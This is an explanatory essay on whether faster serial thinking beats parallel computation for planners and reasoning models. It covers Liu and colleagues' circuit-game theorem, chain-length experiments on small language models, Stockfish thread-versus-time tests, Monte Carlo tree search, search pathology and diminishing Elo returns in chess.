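Liu and colleagues also claim that choosing good actions can be inherently serial. Their proof, in an appendix, uses a decision-maker to measure circuits.

The circuits contain only AND and OR gates, which alternate along every path. Call a gate lit if it puts out 1, and let its depth be the number of gates on the longest path that leads to it from an input. The task is to find the depth of the deepest lit gate. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this to within a fixed factor is P-complete. Liu and colleagues turn it into a game:

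1. The player sees a circuit with its input, and beside it a plain chain of k gates, all of them lit.
2. The player picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, and the other one disappears.
3. In each later round the player may pick one more gate from whatever is left, with enough rounds to pick every gate.
4. If all the chosen gates are lit at the end, the reward is the depth of the deepest one. If any of them is unlit, the reward is zero.

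The chain is guaranteed to be worth k. The circuit is worth the depth of its deepest lit gate, which is hard to compute. A perfect player takes whichever is worth more, so the opening move shows whether the deepest lit gate is deeper than k.

The player can face the same circuit in several games at once, against chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 gates and so on. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, eleven games are enough. If the player prefers the circuit to a chain of 256 gates but not to a chain of 512, the deepest lit gate is at a depth between 256 and 512. If the player is only guaranteed a certain fraction of the best reward, the range is wider, but it still gives the depth to within a fixed factor.

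A fast parallel method for choosing the moves would also give a fast parallel estimate of the depth, which the conjecture rules out. So if the conjecture is true, then for any fast parallel method and any fraction of the best reward, however small, there is a game of this kind in which the method earns less than that fraction.

The theorem is about one artificial family of games. Liu and colleagues conjecture that other decision problems are serial in the same way, but they haven't shown it for chess or for running a ferry route. The theorem guarantees that a bad game exists, but not how often a planner would meet one, and they note that some users could tolerate rare disasters. The theorem also allows for doing the slow thinking in advance. A long learning process could discover a good policy and compress it into a rule that runs quickly, much as Target decided how to respond to theft well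 before a theft occurred. A planner can also always simulate the situation step by step before acting, which takes less time with a serial speed-up.

Experiments with simulated robots provide some support. In the most complex of three control tasks, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than a far larger one with four layers of 4,096. But depth also affects how well a network trains, so the result doesn't show that the task itself needs more steps in sequence.

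### Where the hypothesis stops

The theorems are about the worst case. A problem may be serial in general even if most instances that come up in practice are easy to divide among machines. The work of finding an approximate answer may also be easier to divide. Liu and colleagues mention planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on an estimate for everything after that, which caps the depth. Chess programs do this when they stop searching and evaluate the position.

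They concede that for problems requiring exponential computation, the total amount of computation becomes the obstacle, rather than its depth. Sudoku on ever larger grids is probably one of these problems, since it is NP-complete, so their own example works only for puzzles that can be solved by deduction. Game search is similar, and processors can search its branches in parallel, so planning by search should benefit more from parallel hardware than the circuit value problem does.

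### One long chain or many short ones

The useful experiment on real questions is to give both methods the same number of tokens. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) built a model suited to this. They took a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and added an instruction to each problem to think for a given number of tokens. In training, a correct answer earned one point, and each token above or below the requested length subtracted 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracted 0.3.

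On four sets of mathematics problems, each doubling of the model's reasoning length between 512 and 3,600 tokens raised its score by about the same amount. A second version of the model, which treated the length as a maximum, averaged 46.2 percent with about 720 tokens and 48.5 percent with about 866. The effect of longer chains was less regular on MMLU, a set of exam questions that depend more on knowledge.

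Liu and colleagues compared these results with majority voting, in which the model writes several shorter chains and the most common answer is chosen. With the same total number of tokens, the longer chains did better on all four sets. This is good evidence that serial depth helps, because the model and the number of tokens were the same. However, it comes from one small model working on mathematics, with chains of a few thousand tokens.

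Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide other evidence in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 worked solutions to make s1-32B. To make it think for longer, they blocked its attempts to stop and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 50.0 percent to 53.3 percent when they blocked two attempts to stop, and eventually to 56.7 percent, with chains of reasoning averaging about 7,300 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so the whole gain is two more correct answers.

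The improvement had levelled off by the sixth blocked attempt to stop, and blocking too many could send the model into repetitive loops. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, making the model continue without adding a word lowered its score from 57.6 to 55.1 percent, while adding "Wait" raised it to 59.6. Extra steps therefore help only if the model uses them well, and a serial speed-up doesn't ensure that.

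Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1-32B with voting, and Liu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that science questions need serial reasoning. Even with 64 votes per question, the voting model still scored below s1-32B. But the votes came from the original Qwen model, which hadn't been trained on the 1,000 worked solutions. On the AIME, the original model scored 26.7 percent with a single answer, while s1-32B scored 50.0 percent before any forced lengthening. Much of the advantage must come from training, so this comparison is much weaker evidence for long chains than the one with equal budgets.

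### When answers can be checked

Voting makes poor use of parallel attempts because the right answer has to be the most popular one. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts and makes one particular mistake in 20 percent, a larger vote only makes the mistake more certain to win. With a reliable way to check answers, a single success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

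1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.05 and n = 64, this is about 96 percent. Formal proofs, which a computer can verify line by line, and programs with thorough tests come close to this ideal.

The earlier choice was between 64 attempts of 1,000 tokens and one chain of 64,000. If each short attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and there is a reliable check, the long chain is better only if it succeeds more than 96 percent of the time. But if the solution needs 5,000 tokens that each build on the last, a short attempt can succeed only by luck. Liu and colleagues make the same point about simulating a sequence of events. A planner could generate whole sequences at random and check them in parallel, but the number needed to find a consistent one grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

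For most questions the available checks are imperfect. Muennighoff and colleagues tested REBASE, a search method that uses one such check. It explores 16 lines of reasoning at a time, with a separate model scoring each step, and puts more effort into the lines that score well. On the AIME problems, s1-32B improved more with REBASE than with voting or longer chains of reasoning.

That is a success for parallel reasoning, although the comparison favoured REBASE in two ways. The token counts left out the scoring model's work. And when Muennighoff and colleagues asked for chains of up to 512 steps, the model exceeded its context window, the maximum length of text it can handle, on 12 of the 30 problems, and its score fell steeply. A faster model would have the same problem, because speed does not enlarge the window. Parallel attempts avoid it because each has its own window. REBASE is also a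 hybrid of parallel and serial reasoning, since it continues the promising lines, so a good idea can still develop over many steps.

The same team found that a longer chain can be a sign of mistakes. They had s1-32B answer each problem repeatedly until its reasoning came in under a length limit, and it scored higher with tight limits than with loose ones. They attribute this to the model writing short chains when its approach is right from the start, and long ones when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. Many parallel attempts can therefore find a short solution that a single attempt would miss, but the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, required an average of 655 attempts per answer. The best score was 40 percent, well below the 56.7 percent from forced lengthening.

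Developers can use the methods together. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the successor to s1-32B combines longer chains with both voting and REBASE.

### Eight threads or eight times as long

Chess programs allow a more precise comparison, because a tester can have a program play thousands of games against itself and give one side either more processors or more time. For a program that runs on one processor, having eight times as much time is equivalent to an eightfold serial speed-up.

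The developers of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, tested both more threads and more time. Their baseline was Stockfish on a single thread, meaning one stream of computation, with 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds a move. Over a thousand games against this baseline, Stockfish with eight threads scored 73.7 points per hundred games, making it 178.6 Elo stronger. Over another thousand games, Stockfish with one thread and eight times as much time scored 77.8 points per hundred, making it 217.9 Elo stronger. Each Elo figure has a margin of error of about 15, so the advantage of time over threads is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

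Eight threads thus gained 82 percent as much Elo as one thread did from eight times as much time. If every doubling of time adds the same number of points, using eight threads was equivalent to giving one thread about 5.5 times as much time. The developers also ran a direct match at a faster pace, ten seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, in which the eight-thread version lost to a single thread with eight times as much time by 66 Elo, plus or minus 7.

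In *Elo gain by core doubling* (2020), the computer-chess tester fastgm played Stockfish 11 and a rival program, Komodo 14, each against a copy of itself with half as many threads. The tests went up to 128 threads, with 3,000 games per match, also at ten seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move.

| Threads | Stockfish 11 | Komodo 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | +91 | +78 |
| 4 against 2 | +81 | +74 |
| 8 against 4 | +66 | +59 |
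| 16 against 8 | +49 | +43 |
| 32 against 16 | +46 | +25 |
| 64 against 32 | +47 | +33 |
| 128 against 64 | +14 | +4 |

The drop in the last row is mostly due to the hardware. The processor had 64 cores, so with 128 threads each core had to run two at once. The decline in the rows above could mean that threads work together less efficiently in large numbers, or that extra computation helps a program less when it already does a lot. Another forum member pointed out that these are separate effects and that they can't be distinguished by matches between different numbers of threads.

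fastgm also timed Stockfish as it searched the opening position to a depth of 28 plies. One thread needed 23.8 seconds and 64 threads needed 9.4. The 64 threads examined about 60 times as many positions per second, but they reached the same depth only 2.5 times as soon, because they examined 24 times as many positions along the way. This makes the threads look worse than they are. It was a single run from one position, and the extra positions weren't all wasted. A broader search finds good moves that a narrow one cuts off, so Stockfish gains more strength from extra threads than the nominal depth suggests.

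The Stockfish developers later measured the loss more directly. They fixed the number of positions the program could examine and measured how many more a version with many threads needed to play as well as a single thread. This excess rose slowly with the number of threads and fell as the searches became longer. At the largest budget they tested, 240 million positions per game plus 2.4 million per move, 64 threads needed about twice as many positions, so they were about as useful as one thread running 32 times as fast.

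The developers extended the trend to the much longer searches of computer championships and estimated that more than 300 threads could work at 80 percent efficiency or better, as long as each thread kept up its speed. They had some reason to call this extrapolation a leap of faith, since it extends to search budgets about 2,000 times the largest they measured.

The threads search the same position in slightly different ways and share a table of results. In a brief search, they probably duplicate much of each other's work before the table holds anything useful. In a longer search, they have more results to share and more branches to spread across. If this explanation is right, parallel hardware is a poor substitute for speed mainly in quick decisions, and a much better one in long searches.

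### Trials that depend on earlier trials

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best-known Go programs, depends more explicitly on order. It works in trials. Each trial follows a line of moves down the tree, estimates how good the resulting position is, and updates the record of every move along the way. To choose a move, a common version of the method takes the one with the highest value of

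w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of trials that have used the move, w is their total score, N is the number of trials for all the moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials.

Suppose moves A and B have had ten trials each, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and c is 0.5. The formula gives about 0.87 for A and 0.77 for B, so the next trial goes to A. If that trial is a loss, A still leads by 0.81 to 0.78. After a second loss, A falls to 0.75, below B's 0.78, so the next trial goes to B.

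Eight processors that start their trials together can't use one another's results. All eight would choose A, although a serial search would have left it after two losses. A standard remedy is to count each unfinished trial as a loss until its result arrives. The first two processors then try A and the third tries B. But if the trials of A turn out to be wins, a serial search would have stayed with A, so the third processor has examined the wrong move. With or without this remedy, the parallel search makes some choices with less information than a serial search of the same size.

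The harm from missing results depends on how many results the search already has. A few can easily change the choice between two moves with ten trials each, but they hardly affect the choice between moves with 100,000 each. The harm should therefore be greatest in short searches and newly opened branches, and should shrink as the search goes on, as it does in Stockfish.

Liu and colleagues treat Monte Carlo tree search as a way of adding serial computation. They cite experiments with the board game Hex in which play improved as the search expanded more positions. But the number of positions measures total computation, not how much of it was serial. Measuring how much it matters to run trials in sequence would require keeping the number of trials fixed and varying how many run at once. Liu and colleagues call for tests of real tasks with varying mixtures of serial and parallel computation.

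## How much further ahead a faster planner can search

A planner that thinks k times as fast can examine k times as many positions before the same deadline, but it doesn't see k times as far ahead. If every position offers b moves, a search d plies deep ends in b^d positions. A planner with time for N positions therefore reaches a depth of about

d = log N / log b

This leaves out the positions on the way down, which add little in a wide tree, about 3 percent with 35 moves per position.

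Multiplying the number of positions examined, N, by k adds log k / log b plies, where b is the branching factor. A given speed-up therefore adds the same number of plies to a shallow search as to a deep one. To double its depth, a planner has to square the number of positions it examines.

Chess has 35 to 38 moves per position on average, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and Go has about 250. The ferry planner in the earlier example had two. The table shows how many plies each speed-up adds if the planner examines every move.

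| Moves per position | k = 52 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ferry example) | 5.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 35 (chess) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 250 (Go) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In chess, a planner with a year to think for every week its rival has would search about one ply (one player's move) deeper. Even with the 10,000-fold speed advantage of transistors over neurons, it would search fewer than three plies deeper.

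### Alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs search much deeper than this because they don't examine every move. The oldest method of skipping moves safely is alpha-beta pruning, and the ferry planner's small tree can show how it works.

She starts with adding a sailing, which is worth +2 to her if the rival ignores it and +1 if the rival matches it, so this move guarantees her at least +1. Next she considers cutting fares, and first evaluates the position where the rival matches the cut, which is worth −5. She can stop there, because the rival can hold her to −5 whatever the other reply is worth, and adding a sailing guarantees her more. She has found the same move as a full search would, with three evaluations instead of four. In a larger tree, the position she skipped would have had thousands of others below it.

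The saving depends on the order of her search. If she had started with cutting fares, she would have had no guarantee to compare it with and would have needed all four evaluations. Pruning works best when the planner examines the best move first and, for every other move, the strongest reply first. These aren't known in advance, so programs usually search one ply deep, then two, then three, and use each search to estimate the best move order for the next.

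With perfect ordering, the planner must consider every reply the rival could make but only one good answer to each, so the number of positions grows by a factor of b every second ply, or √b per ply on average. A four-ply search of a game with 35 moves per position ends in 1,500,625 positions without pruning and 2,449 with ideal pruning. Since log √b is half of log b, a given speed-up adds twice as many plies with ideal pruning as without it. In chess, a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9 plies instead of 1.9.

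### The effective branching factor of Stockfish

Modern chess programs also commonly rank moves by how good they look, then search the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this can miss the best move, but it saves so much work that the programs play better overall.

How much deeper a faster program can search depends on its effective branching factor, conventionally the ratio of the positions it examines in one round of deepening to those it examined in the round before. In the forum thread *Branching Factor of top engines*, Laskos quotes another member's counts for Stockfish 3 on 24 test positions. Between 13 and 16 plies, the factor ranged from 1.53 to 1.81, far below even the 5.9 of ideal alpha-beta pruning.

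The Stockfish developers have since counted the positions that successive versions examined in a single search from the start of a game.

| Nominal depth | Stockfish 9 | Stockfish 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plies | 6,651,739 | 631,058 |
| 30 plies | 208,471,933 | 6,276,969 |
| 40 plies | 3,652,327,064 | 41,399,955 |

Stockfish 17 searched ten times as many positions to reach depth 30 as to reach depth 20, so a tenfold speed-up added about ten plies. Stockfish 9 searched 31 times as many, so a tenfold speed-up added only 6.7 plies on average over the same range. At depth 50, Stockfish 17 had still searched fewer than a thousand times as many positions as at depth 20, so a thousandfold speed-up added more than thirty nominal plies, compared with 1.9 plies for an unpruned search.

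The counts are irregular, since each comes from one search of one position. Between depths 20 and 50, each further ply required Stockfish 17 to search between 2 and 126 percent more positions. The growth also slowed as the search deepened. From depth 10 to depth 20, the count rose 174-fold, so ten times the speed would add only about 4.5 plies in that range. The developers define the branching factor as the d-th root of the count at depth d, which averages over all these stages. This gives 1.69 for Stockfish 17 at depth 30, but over the previous ten plies the count grew by a factor of only 1.26 per ply. For a program that already searches this deeply, the lower figure determines how much further ahead more speed will let it search.

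Nominal depth overstates how thoroughly the program searches, however. With 6.3 million positions, a search that used only ideal alpha-beta pruning would get between eight and nine plies deep. Stockfish reaches a nominal 30 because it follows a few lines that far or further and drops most of the others much earlier. In one of the developers' tests at a fixed depth of 18, Stockfish played 46 Elo better when it had to find the two best moves instead of one, which made it search more widely. Searches of the same nominal depth can therefore differ a good deal in quality, and depths reached by Stockfish 9 and Stockfish 17 aren't directly comparable.

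Even so, the comparison between versions shows that better selection of moves lowers b, so every speed-up adds more depth. Good judgement can replace some search, as the earlier ferry example showed, but judgement about which moves to ignore also makes extra speed more useful.

### Learned judgement in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes three ways the program can estimate how good a new position is: playing random moves to the end of the game, applying a formula written by experts, or using a neural network. The selection rule given earlier, w/n + c × √(ln N / n), then determines where the next trial goes, using nothing specific to the game. A move with no trials has an infinite bonus, so in a position with 35 moves the program tries each of them once before it tries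 any of them twice.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a network with two outputs. One is an evaluation of the position. The other is a policy, which gives each move a probability before any search has taken place. The program tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation from the move's trials so far, P is the policy's probability for the move, and n, N and c have the same meaning as in the earlier rule.

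Suppose the policy gives three moves a probability of 0.3 each and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among 32 others. If all the moves have the same Q, the program runs nearly 290 trials on the favoured three before it tries any of the rest. If it concentrates on three moves at every turn, the tree grows roughly as 3^d rather than 35^d, and a thousandfold speed-up adds 6.3 plies instead of 1.9. The learned evaluation also helps, because more accurate scores let the program abandon bad lines after fewer trials.

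A misleading policy makes speed less valuable. If the best move is one of the 32, much of the extra computation goes into the wrong lines first. The bonus for a neglected move keeps rising with √N, so the search will eventually try it unless P is zero, as it in effect is for a deal with hotels that the ferry planner never thinks of.

A policy may also do some look-ahead of its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that a chess network takes future moves into account when choosing its current one. Some of the plies that a faster search would add may therefore duplicate look-ahead the network already learned in training.

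### When further thought is worth having

Extra plies help only if they lead to a different and better move. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a theory of when to think and when to act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A reasoner should stop computing when no available computation has a positive value.

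Suppose a chess program estimates that move A will score 0.60 on average and move B 0.50. If it stops now, it plays A. It could instead search B further, which is equally likely to raise B's estimate to 0.70 or lower it to 0.30. The program gains 0.10 by switching to B if the estimate rises, and gains nothing if it falls, because it still plays A. The extra search is therefore worth 0.05 on average, before accounting for the time it takes.

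Now suppose that looking into B would move its estimate only to 0.55 or 0.45. The program would learn something about B but play A in either case, so the computation has no value. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that in some problems, a planner that always picks the most informative computation gets an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had.

A serial speed-up reduces the time penalty for a computation without changing the computation's effect on the decision. If time pressure makes the penalty for the first computation 0.06, the program should skip it and play A. A tenfold speed-up reduces the penalty to 0.006, which makes the first computation well worth doing, but the second isn't worth doing at any speed.

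This also explains why returns to thinking usually fall. As a search goes on, each new result changes the estimates less. After ten trials with an average of 0.5, one win raises a move's average to 0.545, but after a thousand trials, one win raises it only to 0.5005. The search also tends to separate the best move from the bad ones. The close rivals that remain may be almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Christopher Whittington made a related point about chess programs in a forum thread that Blass (2026) started. Each round of a deepening search takes longer than the last, so the program has fewer chances per minute to change its choice of move.

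Returns don't have to fall smoothly, though. In the same thread, Blass imagined a game that ends after 20 chess moves, with White winning if the number of possible 50-ply continuations is even and Black winning if it is odd. If it takes 24 hours to work out who has won, a program gains nothing from having two hours instead of one, because a partial count doesn't show whether the total is even or odd. Extra speed helps only if it lets the program finish in time. A moderate speedup is more useful in ordinary games, where a partial search usually gives a partial answer.

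Planners can also underestimate the value of thinking if they consider one computation at a time. Suppose two moves have had ten trials each, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.5. One win for the weaker move raises its average to 0.545 and a second raises it to 0.583, but the other move is still ahead. A third win in a row raises the average to 0.615, which changes the choice. Tuisov calls the value of one computation followed by an immediate decision *myopic*, and the value that includes the best use of later computations *dynamic*. In this example, the myopic value of another trial is zero, but the dynamic value is positive if the program has time for at least three.

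Calculating the dynamic value exactly is generally as hard as the original search problem, so programs approximate it. Russell and Wefald had encouraging results when they used their approximation to control search in the board game Othello, according to *Selecting Computations* (2014). Later researchers used the value of information to choose which first move a Monte Carlo search should examine next, and *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports significant improvements from this simple change. Like a good policy, this method lets a planner use its extra steps where they are most likely to affect its decision.

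### When deeper search makes worse choices

Tuisov also proves that, leaving aside the time and resources it uses, a computation never has a negative expected value, because the reasoner can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. But the proof assumes a reasoner that gives each new result its proper weight. Minimax search doesn't do that, because it treats the estimates at the bottom of the tree as exact. Abramson (2013) calls this "a cardinal sin of statistics" in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*.

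Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that searching deeper leads to worse moves in some games, a phenomenon known as search pathology. Suppose an evaluation labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10 percent of the time, with independent errors. A player has five moves, all of which lose. Because the search takes the highest value, it will wrongly label the player's position a win if the evaluation gets even one of the five wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. Mistaking a win for a loss becomes rarer on the player's turns, but on the opponent's turns the search takes the lowest value, so that mistake becomes more common and the first becomes rarer. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) explains that in simple models of this kind, the chance of choosing the wrong move approaches one half as the search gets deeper.

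Nau tested this on a game that Judea Pearl invented to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player divides it vertically into b parts and keeps one, then the other divides that part horizontally into b parts and keeps one, and they alternate until one square remains. The player who moves last wins if that square holds a 1. An obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s, and the count becomes much more reliable towards the end of the game.

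Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a search would choose a winning move over a losing one when each player had two options per turn. With 15 moves left, a search one ply (one player's move) deep was right 58.8 percent of the time. A 13-ply search, which ends in about 8,000 positions, was right 50.1 percent of the time, about the same as chance. A 14-ply search was always right, because at that depth the counts used to evaluate positions identified the winner exactly.

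He also devised a second game with the same moves but a different way of filling the board. Every move adds or subtracts a point of "strength", and a final square holds a 1 if the moves leading to it add up to a positive total. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar strength. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) compared the two games in simulations with five options per turn and seven moves left.

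| Search depth | Correct choices, Pearl's game | Correct choices, related positions similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 plies | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 plies | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 plies | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 plies | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 plies | 100% | 100% |

Chess and draughts are probably more like the second game. A player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves, so neighbouring positions tend to be similarly good or bad, and a single misleading evaluation does less damage.

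Other features of ordinary games also protect them from pathology. Pearl showed that in games like his, the evaluation's error must fall by more than half with every ply to prevent pathology, which is difficult. He also showed that the problem disappears if some lines end early, as chess games do with a quick checkmate, because deeper searches find more of these endings and their values are exact. Abramson tested a variation in Pearl's game, where no line ends early. He changed the evaluation to recognise some obvious forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s. This fixed the problem in every case where deeper search had made play worse with the simple count.

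Luštrek and colleagues found that neighbouring positions don't strictly need to be similar for deeper search to help. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, describes a model like Beal's in which positions have a range of values instead of just win or loss. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so it takes several moves to get from an even position to one that is clearly won or lost. Deeper searches reach more of these clear positions, where an error of ordinary size doesn't turn a win into a loss. Deeper search therefore helps in this model, although pathology returns if the evaluation has too few distinct values. Chess has all of these protections, so the success of deeper search in chess doesn't show which of them matters most.

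Looking further ahead can still make choices worse. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where this happened in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, the study found the effect was strongest where there were many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differed a lot, and the evaluation was coarse.

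Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can also make worse choices when it searches more. They generated artificial games in which a player with a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability. When that probability was 1, more trials led to worse choices at every setting they tried. When it was 0.5, the problem almost vanished. They also analysed chess positions with Stockfish and found that in 40 to 50 percent of their sample, more than 90 percent of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. But that share varies greatly between chess positions, whereas it was constant in their artificial games, and they left open whether Monte Carlo search ever behaves this way in practice.

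Nau tried to fix this problem by replacing minimax with a method that treats evaluations as probabilities of winning. This removed the pathology in Pearl's game and produced noticeably more correct choices, although in a tournament of 3,200 games it won only slightly more often than minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend testing how a program's choices change with the amount of search before relying on it. Such tests would also show when a faster planner should stop searching.

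Luštrek reports that pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, is common but not very strong when programs find paths across the maps of commercial computer games. Part of the reason is that the program he studied searches d steps ahead and then takes d steps before it searches again, so a deeper search means fewer searches. A serial speed-up would remove this cause if it let the planner look far ahead and still search again at every step.

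## What extra thinking time buys in chess, Go and Hex

Games are a clean test of a serial speed-up, because a program that thinks k times as long examines the same positions in the same order as one that runs k times as fast. The rules stay the same while it thinks, and the opponent can't move until its turn.

The Stockfish developers have tested both slowing the program down and giving it more time. In one test, they switched off a shortcut in its calculations, which left its evaluations the same but cut its speed from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, this lowered its rating by about 68 Elo, with a margin of error of about 10, or 76 Elo for each halving of speed. In the earlier test, giving a single thread eight times as much time gained 218 Elo at the same time control, or 73 for each doubling. The two tests used different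 openings, so the close agreement is partly luck.

A faster program may also need more memory for its table of results. In 60-second games, Stockfish played as well with a 16-megabyte table as with a 64-megabyte one. With four times as long to think, it was 21 Elo weaker with 16 megabytes than with 256 megabytes.

### From Belle to Stockfish

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson tested how much deeper search helped his chess machine Belle by having it play 20-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. These results put the deeper searcher ahead by about 241 and 168 Elo points, but with so few games, the difference between the two leads could easily be chance.

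In a larger experiment, Thompson matched versions of Belle that searched between four and nine plies against one another. At first each ply added about 250 rating points, but the gains fell off once Belle's rating passed about 2000. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as long, or about two and a half doublings of speed, 250 points per ply is about 100 per doubling. In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled roughly calculating at the time that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would contend for the world title. He admitted he couldn't tell where the curve would flatten.

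Later programs played enough games to show the flattening clearly. A tester had Houdini 3, a leading chess program in 2013, play against itself with one side allowed to examine twice as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Gain from doubling | Expected score after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 Elo | 85% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 Elo | 80% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 Elo | 74% |
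| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 Elo | 69% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 Elo | 66% |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 Elo | 61% |

The eleven doublings in the series add 1,920 Elo in total. The first five add 1,207 and the last five add 557, although each group of five is a 32-fold speed-up.

Another tester repeated the exercise with Stockfish 8 in 2021, starting with 90-second games and repeatedly halving the time. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 Elo, compared with the 70 that chess programmers usually quote. He played only 100 games at that pace, so the margin of error is several tens of points, and the true figure could be close to zero or much nearer to 70. When games were already very short, each halving lowered the rating far more.

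The same tester estimated that Stockfish 8 plays at about 3400 Elo on a modern computer and would play at about 3000 on a home computer from 1997. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year, was rated about 2860. By the tester's figures, a good home processor from 2021 ran Stockfish 8 about 560 times as fast as one from 1999. A speed-up of several hundred times therefore added roughly 400 Elo to a program that was already better than any human.

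Komodo followed a similar curve. According to figures in *Doubling of time control*, a computer-chess forum thread, eight successive doublings of its thinking time added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo. In total, Komodo gained 766 Elo from 256 times as much thinking time.

A small speed-up improves play less in longer games. The Stockfish developers found that running the program 16 percent faster gained 32 Elo points in 10-second games and 21 in 60-second games.

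### Why the gains shrink

The simplest explanation is that strong programs draw most of their games against each other, and draws keep the score close to 50 percent. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game chess match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six times and drew 839 times. Its score was 57 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo. Draws are rare in shogi (Japanese chess), and there AlphaZero won 91 percent of its games against Elmo, the champion program, which corresponds to a lead of more than 400 Elo.

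A set of matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 makes it possible to estimate how much draws matter. The developers used two collections of openings. One starts the players roughly level, and the other gives one side an advantage, which makes draws less common. They played each opening twice with the colours reversed, then calculated a second rating from the pairs of games. It compares the pairs that each program won and ignores those that finished level:

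100 × log₁₀(pairs won / pairs lost)

The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained when the developers doubled its time but left Stockfish 17's at 10 seconds a game in the shorter matches and 60 in the longer ones. A pair of games counts double if the same program won both.

| Openings and rating | 40 to 80 seconds | 240 to 480 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Level openings, Elo | 26 | 12 |
| Level openings, pair rating | 61 | 53 |
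| Unequal openings, Elo | 59 | 42 |
| Unequal openings, pair rating | 57 | 48 |

The two rating scales have different units, so values can be compared only within a row. From level openings, the gain from a doubling fell by more than half in the longer games when measured in Elo, but by only 13 percent when measured in pair rating. Much of the apparent fall in the value of speed therefore comes from draws. The remaining decline appears in all four rows.

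A second explanation is that the programs are approaching perfect play, where extra time can't help. In the Komodo thread, Kai Laskos estimated that the gain from doubling thinking time would vanish at a rating of 3700 to 3800, when Komodo would draw every game against itself. Another member, Ajedrecista, fitted a curve to the eight measured gains. It predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 Elo for the next four doublings, and an upper limit of about 863 Elo for all doublings combined. The curve fitted well, with an average error of seven Elo, but the limit came from averaging eight estimates, not from games played near it.

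Laskos later withdrew his general claims. In 2020 he wrote that the gain from doubling depends on the openings, the opponents, and how the rating system treats draws. He also no longer thought that a perfect player would have a fixed rating. A program that looked up perfect moves in a complete table might repeatedly draw with a weaker program, while an imperfect program could sometimes provoke the same opponent into a losing mistake and so earn a higher rating.

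Evidence also suggests that returns diminish well short of perfect play. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search against Stockfish 13.

| Trials per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
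| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase added only about 41 Elo per doubling, although much better play was clearly possible, since the program was still some 400 points below the top of the Stockfish 13 scale. Part of the decline may come from parallel search, because Braun ran one trial at a time in the smaller searches and up to 16 at once in the largest. Draws may also have contributed, since 56 of the 100 games used to set the highest rating were drawn. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points.

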